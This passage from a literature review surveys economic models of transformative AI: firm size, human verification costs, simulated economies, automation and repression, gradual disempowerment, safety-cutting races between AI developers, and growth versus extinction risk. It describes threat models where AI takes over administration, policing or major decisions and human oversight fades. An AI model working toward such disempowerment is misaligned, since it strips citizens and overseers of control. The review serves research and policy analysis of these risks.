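The formula and numbers in the 14-person economy are illustrative. Imas and colleagues call the formula "a little 'ad hoc'" and don't estimate it from real firms. Replacing 1.75 with 1 would reduce the best size at a coordination of 0.75 from 6 to 3. The best size would reach 100,000 employees only if coordination were about 0.99998, so the formula isn't a realistic scale for human organisations. The threshold is more general than the numbers, because the proof works for many formulas in which output per worker eventually rises or falls with size.

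Some early evidence suggests that AI teams are below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate by Ord that the output of AI teams grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. Ten times as many agents would then produce only three to five times as much, but they would have to produce more than ten times as much to pass the threshold. The estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner, which is a major reason to use a team.

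*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, an INSEAD working paper, finds that the failures in 1,642 records of AI teams at work fit almost perfectly into the classic problems of human organisations. This supports applying theories of the firm to AI, but it doesn't show how large an AI firm could grow.

Imas and colleagues propose several measurements that would test their model:

- How output changes with the number of identical AI copies when each has the same compute, repeated for each new generation of models.
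- How much firms spend on AI compared with their payroll, and how large they are when AI agents count as workers.
- Whether firms that use only or mainly AI are taking over markets.
- How workers with different skills move between employers, and what happens to their pay.

The paper includes AI copies in its definition of firm size, so employee counts alone can't show whether firms are getting smaller. Yet it treats a finding that startups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than similar startups as a sign that they are. By the paper's own definition, a startup with fewer employees and thousands of agents could be larger than its rivals.

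### When checking is the bottleneck

Even a perfectly coordinated AI firm has to produce work that customers can trust. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human checking, which they call verification, will become the main limit on the economy. Their model compares the cost of automating a task, which falls as compute grows, with the cost of checking the result:

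Cost of checking = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience

Firms check the result only if the cost fits their budget. Combining the two costs gives four cases:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | AI does the work and people check it | AI does the work and nobody checks it properly |
| **Expensive to automate** | People do the work and others can check it | People do the work and others have to trust them |

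A mathematical proof is quick to check, but it may take years to learn whether a corporate strategy has worked. Catalini and colleagues worry most about work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A firm gains from using AI for such work, while other people bear much of the harm if it goes wrong. Using AI to check AI could save money, but both systems may have the same blind spots.

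Automation can also make checking more expensive, because people become experts partly by doing routine work. In the model, experience settles at the share of time people spend on routine work and practice, divided by the rate at which experience fades. If routine work takes 60% of people's time, practice takes 10%, and experience fades by 10% a year, it settles at 0.7 ÷ 0.1, or 7. If AI cuts routine work to 20%, experience falls to 3, and each check costs 2.3 times as much at the same wage. More practice, for example in simulations, could prevent this.

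Catalini and colleagues say that verification strictly caps the value of AI's work, but their equations don't impose a cap. In their model, only checked AI work is useful, and it combines with human expertise at an elasticity of substitution of one. If the two have equal weight, ten times as much checked work raises effective labour by a factor of about 3.2, and more checked work raises it further. The share of work that people can check depends on the types of task, not on how many agents are working, so adding agents never exhausts the checkers' time. A cap would require a limit on checkers' hours or an elasticity below one. The model also takes wages, checking budgets and the growth of compute as given.

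Their typical firm has one person setting goals, many AI agents doing the work, and a few experts checking it and accepting liability. It would employ very few people but could be enormous by the measure in *Organizing Intelligence*. If an AI firm had to pay people to check every unit of output, its cost per unit could not fall below the cost of that check, however well its agents coordinated. Giant AI firms therefore seem more likely in fields where checking is cheap. To test this, researchers would need to record what it costs to check AI's work in different fields, how much goes unchecked, and whether people who start their careers after automation become worse at checking.

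### Simulated economies

Agent-based simulations can include slow adjustments and differences between firms, which these models leave out. The modeller gives many simulated people or companies their own rules, lets them interact and records what happens. An early example from 2021, described in *Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model* (2026), simulates US workers moving between occupations after automation.

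*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) also considers who owns the AI. In the model, if a foreign company collects licence fees worth about an eighth of a country's output, foreigners eventually own around 70% of the country's capital. A tax on AI revenue where it is earned can reach those fees, which corporate taxes and taxes on robots or compute mostly miss. These results depend on assumptions about saving and investment. The model also combines all companies into one sector, so it can't show whether firms grow or shrink.

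Newer simulations use language models to make firms' decisions. In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), simulated firms decide whether to adopt AI over 300 days. When insurance is available, 84% of firms adopt AI and an average of 1.3 firms go bankrupt, compared with 75% and 4.3 without insurance. Real managers might respond differently from language models, so the direction of the effect is more useful than its size.

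*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) simulates a job market in which an AI agent can do several jobs at once. When agents can take on more jobs, fewer of them end up with most of the work, especially if all jobs need the same skill. Copying alone could therefore concentrate a market, even if AI never passed the coordination threshold.

Simulations that use language models are still small. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) finds that economic simulations often contain only two agents and follow fixed rules. These simulations have shown that AI agents can learn to divide up a market without an explicit agreement, but two-agent models can't show how an economy with thousands of firms would reorganise.

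## What do models say about democracy and political power?

Most of the models so far take laws and governments as given. In the extreme 2030 scenario, for example, restoring office workers' income would take about 9% of GDP, but the model can't show whether a government would transfer that much or whether those workers could force it to. A smaller group of models addresses these questions, and several of them build on a theory about the nineteenth century.

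### Why elites extended the vote

Most Western countries extended voting rights during the nineteenth century, and large redistribution programmes followed. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites extended these rights to prevent revolution. Elites could have offered money instead, but the poor had no reason to believe the payments would continue once the unrest died down.

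A simple game with made-up numbers shows the problem. An economy produces 100 a year for five years, of which workers earn 30 and a small elite gets 70. Workers are organised enough to revolt only in the first year. A revolution would destroy some output but give workers 48 a year, or 240 in total. Without one, they would earn 150. The elite can respond in four ways:

- **Pay workers off now.** Even if the elite hands over its entire first-year income, workers get only 220, so they still revolt.
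- **Promise them 20 a year.** This adds up to 250, which beats revolution. But the elite can safely break its promise from the second year on, and workers know it.
- **Give them the vote.** Workers can then set taxes that bring them 20 a year, so they don't need to trust the elite.
- **Repress the revolt.** This suits the elite better than democracy if it costs less than 100, the total it would lose in taxes.

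Democracy therefore depends on the threat of revolt being credible and repression being expensive. In their 2006 book, Acemoglu and Robinson add that democracy lasts only while elites have no strong incentive to overthrow it.

Some historical evidence supports the theory. Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, cites a test by Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen, who used revolutions in neighbouring countries to measure the threat that European elites faced between 1820 and 1938. Countries were more likely to extend the vote when that threat was high. Workers could also win rights because elites needed their labour. Nikolova (2015), in *Destined for Democracy?*, finds that among the thirteen British American colonies, those that relied on white migrant workers had better representative institutions than those that relied on slaves. She argues that elites offered the vote to attract workers.

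If AGI means that owners don't need workers, strikes don't hurt them, and they have no reason to offer rights to attract more people. Machines that replace police and soldiers could make repression cheaper, and they might never refuse an order to fire on a crowd. But people who have lost their wages give up less by revolting, and there is more wealth to seize. The original theory doesn't determine which effects are stronger.

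### A model of automation and revolt

Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, combine the theory with a task-based model of the economy. Capitalists own all the machines, and workers live on wages. Each worker who could join a revolt has a slightly inaccurate impression of how strong the regime is, and the revolt succeeds if enough of them join. A worker with a high wage has more to lose, and so joins only if success looks very likely. From this, the economists derive a simple formula:

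Chance that the regime survives = (wage + cost of revolting) ÷ reward for a successful revolt

They assume that the reward rises in proportion to capital income per worker. If revolting has no cost besides the lost wage, the formula becomes:

Chance that the regime survives = labour income ÷ (β × capital income)

Here β measures the strength of the threat. With β at 2.5, the regime has a 60% chance of surviving when labour gets 60% of income, and a 27% chance when it gets 40%.

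A single firm ignores this risk when it buys a machine, so Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a "capitalist state" that acts for all owners together. In the first case, the state can only regulate automation. Owners' expected income is their capital income multiplied by the chance of survival. Capital income cancels out, leaving labour income divided by β. A state that cares only about owners would therefore choose the level of automation that maximises wages. The Roman emperor Vespasian reportedly did something similar when he rewarded an engineer for a cheap way to move columns but refused to use it because the poor needed the work.

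The state can also tax everyone to fund public services, which workers lose if they revolt, or it can repress workers, which uses up a fixed share of output. The table below shows both options in the simplest version of the model, where the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. The other settings come from one of the paper's charts: β is 2.5, a dollar of public services is worth three dollars of pay to workers, and repression uses up 60% of output and fails 5% of the time.

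| | 3 units of capital per worker | 10 units of capital per worker |
|---|---|---|
| **Redistribution** | | |
| Tasks automated | 67% | 88% |
| Tax rate | 44% | 48% |
| Chance that the regime survives | 89% | 68% |
| Owners' expected income per worker | 1.33 | 3.42 |
| **Repression** | | |
| Tasks automated | 98% | 99% |
| Chance that the regime survives | 95% | 95% |
| Owners' expected income per worker | 1.17 | 3.83 |

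As capital becomes more plentiful, owners switch from preferring redistribution to preferring repression. When machines take over more work, redistribution gets more expensive and protects owners less, while the cost of repression stays at 60% of output. With 3 units of capital per worker, output would be highest if machines did 75% of tasks, but the repressive state automates 98% because owners gain more from lower wages than they lose from lower output. This leaves total output 18% below its maximum.

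In the long run, nearly all income goes to capital, and the best tax rate for owners approaches 50%. Redistribution then costs them half their income and still leaves some risk of revolt. Owners do better with repression if it costs less than about half of output, or less than 47% if it fails 5% of the time. This holds whenever redistribution can't remove the threat completely, which is the only case that Acemoglu and colleagues analyse. If they are right, owners choose redistribution only where the threat is weak or repression is extraordinarily expensive. Letting firms invent new tasks for workers doesn't change the owners' choice.

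An extension of the model covers a country that starts as a democracy, where workers vote for the highest tax the government can collect. Owners stage a coup if repression would cost them less than that tax. With the settings above, a coup eventually becomes profitable if taxes exceed 62% of income. If AI cut the cost of repression from 60% of output to 20%, that threshold would fall to 24%.

### How far to trust the repression result

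AI could plausibly make repression easier. Acemoglu and colleagues cite *AI-tocracy* (2023), a study by Martin Beraja and others, which compared records of unrest in China with government contracts for facial recognition. Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and those purchases reduced later unrest. This supports the assumption that AI makes repression more effective. But because the study covers a state that was already autocratic and cameras that helped human police, it can't show that AI would topple a democracy or make police unnecessary.

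Past cases of automation suggest that the model's two options, repression and compensation, are realistic, but they don't show that countries move towards repression as they automate. English farm workers rioted against threshing machines in 1830, and labour-saving farm technology has fuelled unrest in Brazil since the 1990s. Mexico's government responded to miners' fears about their jobs with repression, US authorities compensated coal miners, and Brazil used both approaches.

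The past century fits the theory poorly. Capital per worker grew enormously in rich countries, yet most of them became or remained democracies. A defender of the model could reasonably answer that wages also grew and labour kept most of national income, and that AGI might change this. But in that case, past growth does not directly test the prediction.

The model also leaves out two things that matter a great deal for AGI. Workers own no machines, so they have no stake in protecting capital. Automation makes revolt harder only through the assumed cost and failure rate of repression. The long-run result assumes that no revolt has succeeded before then. If repression had a 5% chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one successful revolt within 50 years would be 92%.

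In Ova's model, by contrast, people judge their income against what they are used to, and they revolt only after a sharp fall. They also get used to being poorer, so the opportunity for revolt passes by itself after roughly four to nine years. Slow automation might then never provoke a revolt, whereas in Acemoglu and colleagues' model the risk keeps rising as labour's share of income falls. The speed of automation could therefore matter as much as its extent, but neither model includes both mechanisms. Ova also argues that personalised news feeds make it harder to coordinate a revolt, because people can't tell how many others have seen the same thing.

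### What if people vote on automation?

Politics can affect automation through voting as well as through coups and revolts. In Jacobs and Zamparelli's *Towards a Political Economy of Automation*, people vote on automation, and their votes depend on how much of their income comes from wages and how much from capital.

Suppose new machines would raise average household income from 100 to 105 but cut labour's share from 60% to 55%. Average labour income would fall from 60 to 57.75, while average capital income would rise from 40 to 47.25. A household with average pay and a fifth of the average wealth would vote against the machines, because its income would fall from 68 to 67.2. A household with the same pay but half the average wealth would vote for them, because its income would rise from 80 to 81.4.

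When wealth is more concentrated than labour, a democracy automates less than it should to maximise output. If votes depended on wealth instead, the country might automate too much, because rich voters can gain from a larger capital share even when total output falls. Greater concentration of wealth makes both problems worse.

This result depends on voters having no better way to share the gains. In the example, average income rises by 5, so a tax on the extra capital income could make every household better off. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a related model by Jaideep Roy and Bibhas Saha, in which people with different skills vote on automation and redistribution together. Voters choose either maximum automation with redistribution or moderate automation without it, depending on how productive the machines are and how skills are distributed.

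These models assume that the winning side gets the policy it wants. They can explain a ban on self-driving lorries or a tax on AI companies, but not a government that stops responding to voters.

### The resource curse analogy

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, is about why governments might stop listening to their citizens. Today, leaders need people to run the economy and staff the army, which gives citizens bargaining power. Drago and Laine argue that a state that earns its money from AI would resemble a rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing its citizens' work. Such states often do poorly at raising ordinary people's living standards, which is part of what economists call the resource curse.

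Drago and Laine make their argument in words, but part of it can be put into numbers. Suppose a year of schooling costs a government $10,000 and raises a student's lifetime earnings by $60,000. With a 30% tax rate, the government gets back $18,000. If AI reduces the gain in earnings to $20,000, it gets back only $6,000, so a government that cared only about revenue would close the school. A government that has to win elections might keep it open, because parents value education for other reasons. The argument therefore also has to explain why voters would lose their influence.

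Studies of oil don't fully establish that step. In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that countries that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But such countries may also differ from others in other ways. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that they did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

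Oil states don't always leave their people poor, either. Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries whose governments spend heavily on public services and jobs for citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) repeats the analogy and wrongly claims that most citizens of these two countries live in abject poverty. The Gulf monarchies are better evidence that people can be materially comfortable without much political power.

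The comparison with oil could understate or overstate AGI's effect on citizens' power. Oil revenue replaces tax revenue, but oil states still need soldiers, police and engineers. AGI could replace those people too, so citizens could lose more bargaining power than they have lost in any oil state. But oil revenue often goes directly to the government, whereas AI revenue goes first to private companies, many of them in established democracies. Those governments would have to tax the companies, and voters might still influence how the governments spend the money.

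### Losing influence without a coup

Drago and Laine worry about powerful people who no longer need everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that even the powerful could lose control, without any sudden takeover. The process they describe could happen in a well-run democracy:

1. Governments hand administration, policing and court work to AI because it does the work better or more cheaply.
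2. Laws and decisions become so complex that citizens and officials struggle to understand or challenge them.
3. People use other AI systems to review those decisions, so they depend on AI even when they try to check it.
4. The state relies less on people, and its incentives shift away from serving them. AI-run security forces can also predict and prevent unrest.
5. People still vote, but neither they nor the politicians they elect have much effect on important decisions.

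This is also a verbal argument. A formal version would need to show when officials prefer an AI system they can't check to a slower human one, and why voters don't reverse the choice when results get worse. The model of Catalini and colleagues, in which automation makes checking more expensive by reducing human expertise, could form part of this, but they apply it to firms, which lose customers when their work is bad. Governments face weaker competition, so their mistakes could last longer.

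Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a more hostile scenario, which he presents as unlikely but catastrophic. AI companies become powerful enough to act against a country by cutting off its access to AI. Elites no longer depend on ordinary people, so they dismantle public education and have no reason to support a universal basic income. Carvalho also suggests that people might stop learning skills once AI outperforms them. In that case, democracy could fail without the growth that other models predict.

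The main steps in these arguments have very different kinds of support:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Elites share power when revolt is a real threat and repression is expensive | Formal model, with some historical tests |
| A lower labour share makes revolt more likely | Formal model; Ova's model suggests that sudden losses matter more |
| More capital makes owners prefer repression to redistribution | Formal model, not tested |
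| AI makes repression cheaper or more effective | Assumption, with some evidence from China |
| States that don't need taxes on wages neglect their citizens | Verbal argument, with disputed evidence from oil states |
| AI administration makes elections ineffective | Verbal argument |

### Can voters keep their power?

The strongest reply is that AGI would arrive in countries where adults already have the vote, whereas workers in the nineteenth-century game had to win it from an elite. A majority could tax AI or restrict its use by the police and army while human officials still carry out the laws. Owners who wanted to take that power away would need the cooperation of soldiers, judges and civil servants, at least until machines could replace them. Voters would therefore have time to act if AI transformed office work decades before it could replace an army.

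Governments also redistribute very different amounts without any obvious difference in the threat of revolt. Ova compares Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has everything), for 2019:

| Country | Before taxes and benefits | After taxes and benefits | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.505 | 0.395 | 0.110 |
| United Kingdom | 0.508 | 0.366 | 0.142 |
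| Finland | 0.512 | 0.273 | 0.239 |

Finland reduces inequality by more than twice as much as the United States. Ova nevertheless argues that elites redistribute just enough to prevent revolution. The figures don't show this, and it seems unlikely that Finland's elite faces twice the risk of revolution. Differences in voting systems, unions and public attitudes are more likely explanations. But both countries still depended on human workers in 2019, so comparing them can't show whether redistribution would continue without that dependence.

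Owners of capital might also have an economic reason to share. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models an economy with increasing returns, where producing more lowers the cost of each unit. If AI impoverishes the middle class, the market for mass-produced goods could collapse, which would hurt owners too. Owners might therefore prefer to keep the middle class able to buy these goods. This motive would be weaker if AI also made it cheap to produce small quantities of goods for the rich.

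Governments could instead spread the ownership of AI. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) describes who gets the income from AI labour with a single number, λ. When λ is 0, every household gets the same amount, as if the government gave each one an AI worker to replace its lost wages. When λ is 1, each household's share is proportional to its wealth. The total is the same in both cases, so mass poverty doesn't follow from automation alone.

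But the modeller chooses λ, and in reality someone would have to enforce it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* also leaves out the politics. It compares policies in three scenarios, from AI as a mere tool to the automation of every essential task, but doesn't explain who would vote for those policies. It does explain that ownership matters so much because each person has only one brain, which spreads the ability to work fairly evenly, while nothing limits how many machines one person can own.

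People who receive a guaranteed income can still lack political power, since a government can stop paying it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes an arrangement meant to give people leverage over AI similar to the power workers have when they withhold their labour. Voting shares, or a legal right to switch off part of the AI supply, could provide this leverage, but courts and police would still have to enforce these rights. This is again Acemoglu and Robinson's commitment problem, in which people whose bargaining power is temporary need to turn it into something that others can't easily take back. The tax on AI use proposed in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* follows the same logic, since governments would have to pass it before they lose their incentive to look after citizens.

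### A few models and no estimates

Theoretical work on democracy and political power is much less developed than the economics of growth and wages. A 2024 draft of the research agenda by Brynjolfsson and colleagues lists 16 major questions about transformative AI, and only two are about the concentration of economic and political power. Acemoglu and colleagues say they know of no earlier economic analysis that combines automation with revolt. They found only three related theoretical works on automation, democracy and repression: the two papers by Roy and Saha, and a brief sketch by Acemoglu.

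The parameter values are also guesses. Growth modellers can estimate how easily machines replace workers in today's economy, but nobody has measured how strong the threat of revolt would be in a highly automated country, how much public services would deter it, or how much repression would cost as a share of output. Acemoglu and colleagues vary these numbers from chart to chart to illustrate their results. They call for systematic evidence on how automation affects protest and other political behaviour, and for models that include lobbying and campaign money, which might let owners keep taxes low without a coup.

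The most useful next step would be to model how automation could weaken revolts as well as provoke them. In the current model, owners always have to choose between sharing their income and paying for repression. If security machines made revolt hopeless at little cost, owners would need to do neither. Workers' incomes would then depend on what they could still earn after automation, how widely people owned AI, and whether elections still had any effect.

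## How do models treat races and the risk of catastrophe?

Most of the models so far assume that developers can control AGI. Without that control, owners and voters could not fight over the gains from it. Some economists and philosophers instead build models in which AI might cause a catastrophe, which could be as severe as human extinction. They ask why developers might take risks that none of them wants, and how much risk a society should accept in return for faster growth.

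### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

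A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, neither knows how capable anyone is, and both choose the same safety level, s. One of them then considers cutting its safety by 0.01:

- **Gain:** Its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ μ. Winning instead of the rival is worth s × e, so the gain is 0.01 × s × e ÷ μ.
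- **Loss:** It would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now 0.01 more likely. The loss is 0.01 × ½.

Both teams keep cutting safety until the gain from cutting further equals the loss, which happens at s = μ ÷ 2e. When μ and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team still wins half the time, as it would if both were perfectly safe, but the value of winning is halved.

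With n teams, the safety level is μ ÷ (n × e), up to a maximum of 1. Each team wins less often, so it has less to lose by taking risks. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
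| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A higher μ lowers the risk because it makes skill matter more than cutting corners. Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, as does a leader that can see a rival close behind. The last row is a partial exception, since when enmity is low, the race is safer if everyone knows everyone's capability than if each team knows only its own.

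More teams can also lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. When μ, which measures how much capability matters, is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because a weak, reckless team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

### Can rivals agree to slow down?

The teams in this model choose once and can't negotiate, whereas real developers can watch each other, sign agreements and lobby for rules. Armstrong and colleagues themselves suggest building trust, merging projects and agreeing on safety levels. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing no matter what the other does.

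Whether a country does better by racing depends on how much the winner gains. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each choose between racing and a moratorium. If a country that raced wins, its AI has an 85% chance of avoiding a catastrophe. If a country that paused wins, its AI is safe. The winner gets a payoff of 1, and the loser gets 1 minus the winner's advantage. The table adds an illustrative assumption that equally matched countries each win half the time, but a country that races against a pausing rival wins 80% of the time.

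| Winner's advantage | Payoffs if the rival pauses | Payoffs if the rival races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Pause 0.98, race 0.87 | Pause 0.85, race 0.83 | Always pause |
| 0.3 | Pause 0.85, race 0.82 | Pause 0.68, race 0.72 | Copy the rival |
| 0.6 | Pause 0.70, race 0.76 | Pause 0.47, race 0.60 | Always race |

Only the last row is a prisoner's dilemma. In the middle row, both countries prefer a mutual pause and neither gains by breaking it, but each needs to be confident that the other will pause too.

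*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker result that players race however large the catastrophe would be. The catastrophe would hurt the winner and the loser alike, so it doesn't affect a player's choice between deploying first and letting a rival deploy first. This reasoning assumes that somebody will deploy in any case. If one side's restraint can lead the other to hold back, the size of the catastrophe does matter.

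### Restraint between two companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. The heads of several rival companies soon supported the idea. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them.

In this model, two firms can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, which is slower than AI can advance. Whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

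Suppose that at full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 20% a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 10%. Safety advances at half of full speed, and the annual risk of catastrophe is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety.

Profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both keep pace with safety. Racing is therefore better, even for the two firms together, if the risk of catastrophe is below 5% a year. A leader whose rival will race regardless gives up half of its own 20% by slowing down, so slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the risk is above 10%. Between 5% and 10%, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects the other to do.

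This makes shared danger a possible basis for cooperation. But if AI is already far ahead of safety, the leader may keep racing because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

Secrecy makes cooperation harder because a firm that develops models in private can build a lead before its rival notices. In the example above, with a 6% annual risk and profits discounted at 12% a year, a mutual slowdown lasts only if new models become visible within about three years. If the annual risk is 5.2%, they must become visible within seven months.

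Knowing more about rivals is dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams can use the information only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to check that a rival is keeping an agreement, which explains the apparent contradiction between the two results. Their model is the better guide for developers who are trying to keep an agreement. But it leaves out disagreement about how much AI current safety research can handle, which could wreck an agreement even if both firms were honest.

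Firms may also fail to find their best strategy. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a repeated race game in which unsafe development always yields a higher payoff in the current round but adds to a later risk. Frontier language models adopted extreme policies, while people's choices varied more.

### What a common rule could change

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares a race between three laboratories with a rule that requires each to devote the same share of its compute to capability research. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms top scientists in every field. In the race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under the rule that is best for the three laboratories together, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

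Each laboratory counts only about a third of the danger it creates, because the other two would share the losses, but that alone doesn't explain such a fast race. The laboratories discount the future by 0.25% a month, so each would accept another month's delay if the delay reduced the total hazard by more than three times that, or 0.75 percentage points. (Hazard is close to probability when both are small.) At racing speed, a month's delay reduces the hazard by 8.3 points, so the laboratories would slow down on their own if coming first didn't win them a larger share of the market.

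On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no speed limit or penalties. In Gan's model, such an accord can reduce risk but doesn't slow the race. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25% of its compute on safety would reduce the risk only from 75% to 53.6%. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down less than it does.

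Sharing every research finding immediately would slow the laboratories as much as the rule does, because none of them could get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and keep some results private.

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the strength of competition so that the laboratories race at that speed. The model can therefore show what a rule would change if the scenario were right, but it is not evidence that a real race would take 18 months.

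### Growth against extinction

Even a careful developer with no rivals would have to decide whether AI was worth the risk. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023; final version 2024) assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a fixed chance of human extinction each year that society uses it.

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Each additional year of AI adds 10% to consumption. If the extinction risk is 1% a year, the expected loss is equivalent to 6% of consumption, so society should go ahead. At 2% a year, the loss rises to 12%, and society should never start.

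At 1%, society should stop once people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. When that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ:

- **γ = 1:** Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. Society runs AI for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 33%.
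- **γ = 2:** Each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Society stops after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%.

When γ is 2, satisfaction has an upper limit. If today's level is 6, even infinite consumption can't raise it above 7, so it makes little sense to risk losing 6 for a chance of gaining at most 1.

People with different incomes should also disagree about whether to take the gamble, even though they face the same risk of extinction. At a γ of 2, someone with half the average consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own consumption, so a 2% risk is as bad for them as losing 5% of that consumption. They would accept the gamble that an average person rejects.

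### If AI also lengthens life

In a second model, society takes a single risk when it adopts AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking if the alternative is an economy that grows by 2% a year without AI. In some cases AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
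|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At a γ of 2 or 3, longer life matters far more than unlimited wealth, because extra goods soon add little to people's well-being, while extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way. With Jones's numbers, halving the death rate raises the value of the future by a third, which would justify a 25% risk of catastrophe even if consumption didn't change.

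Caring more about future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With a γ of 2 and infinite consumption, discounting the future much less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI lengthens lives, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too.

These high figures come from comparing AI now with no AI ever. If society could wait 20 years for a safer version, it would keep most of the benefit to future generations without taking such a large risk. Jones acknowledges that waiting might be best. The blog post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds the option of a pause to the model, and in its corrected code, pausing is the best choice for some settings.

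### How much to spend on safety

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that society will build AI despite the risk. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person.

How much of that to spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In the main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years, safety work could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or about $13,000 per person a year, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. The calculation counts only people alive today.

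Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different parameter values, including extinction risks from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending on safety averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was low or safety work achieved little. The case for spending something is therefore stronger than the case for any particular amount. Nobody knows how much the first trillion dollars would reduce the risk, or whether there are enough researchers to use it well.

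In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) study AI that takes over the world's main decisions. ("P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability that AI causes human extinction.) The AI may share human goals and create enormous wealth, or it may cause extinction, either immediately or years later.

One paper models AI that could bring either great wealth or catastrophe. It finds that society should pay a lot to reduce even a small risk of catastrophe, and should perhaps not build such AI if some risk remains. The wealth can outweigh the risk only if there is no limit to the satisfaction people can get from wealth, and even then safety is worth a lot of money. The paper concludes that the world spends alarmingly little on safety. That is plausible, but it depends on the risk being serious and safety research being effective.

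### Adopting AI slowly

The harm could also be less than extinction, and society might learn about it in time. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that may turn out to be harmful, for example by spreading disinformation or enabling cyberattacks. If it turns out to be harmful, some industries that have adopted it can't switch back.

In their example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average. By Bayes' rule, the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. Industries should therefore adopt AI gradually, starting with those where it could do the least damage.

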